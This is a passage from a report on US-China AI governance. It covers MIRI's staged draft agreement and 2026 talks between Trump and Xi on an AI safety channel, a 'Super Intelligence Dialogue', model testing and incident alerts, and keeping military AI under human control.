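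In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, governments would adopt it in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would track chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that.

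The two governments have taken early steps of this kind. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their officials discussed AI during trade consultations before the September 2026 summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping. At the summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence as Scher and colleagues define it.

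The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

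Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States published its new rule on remote access to AI chips. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

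Trump later told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. He said they had not gone into definitions when asked what these safeguards would be, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
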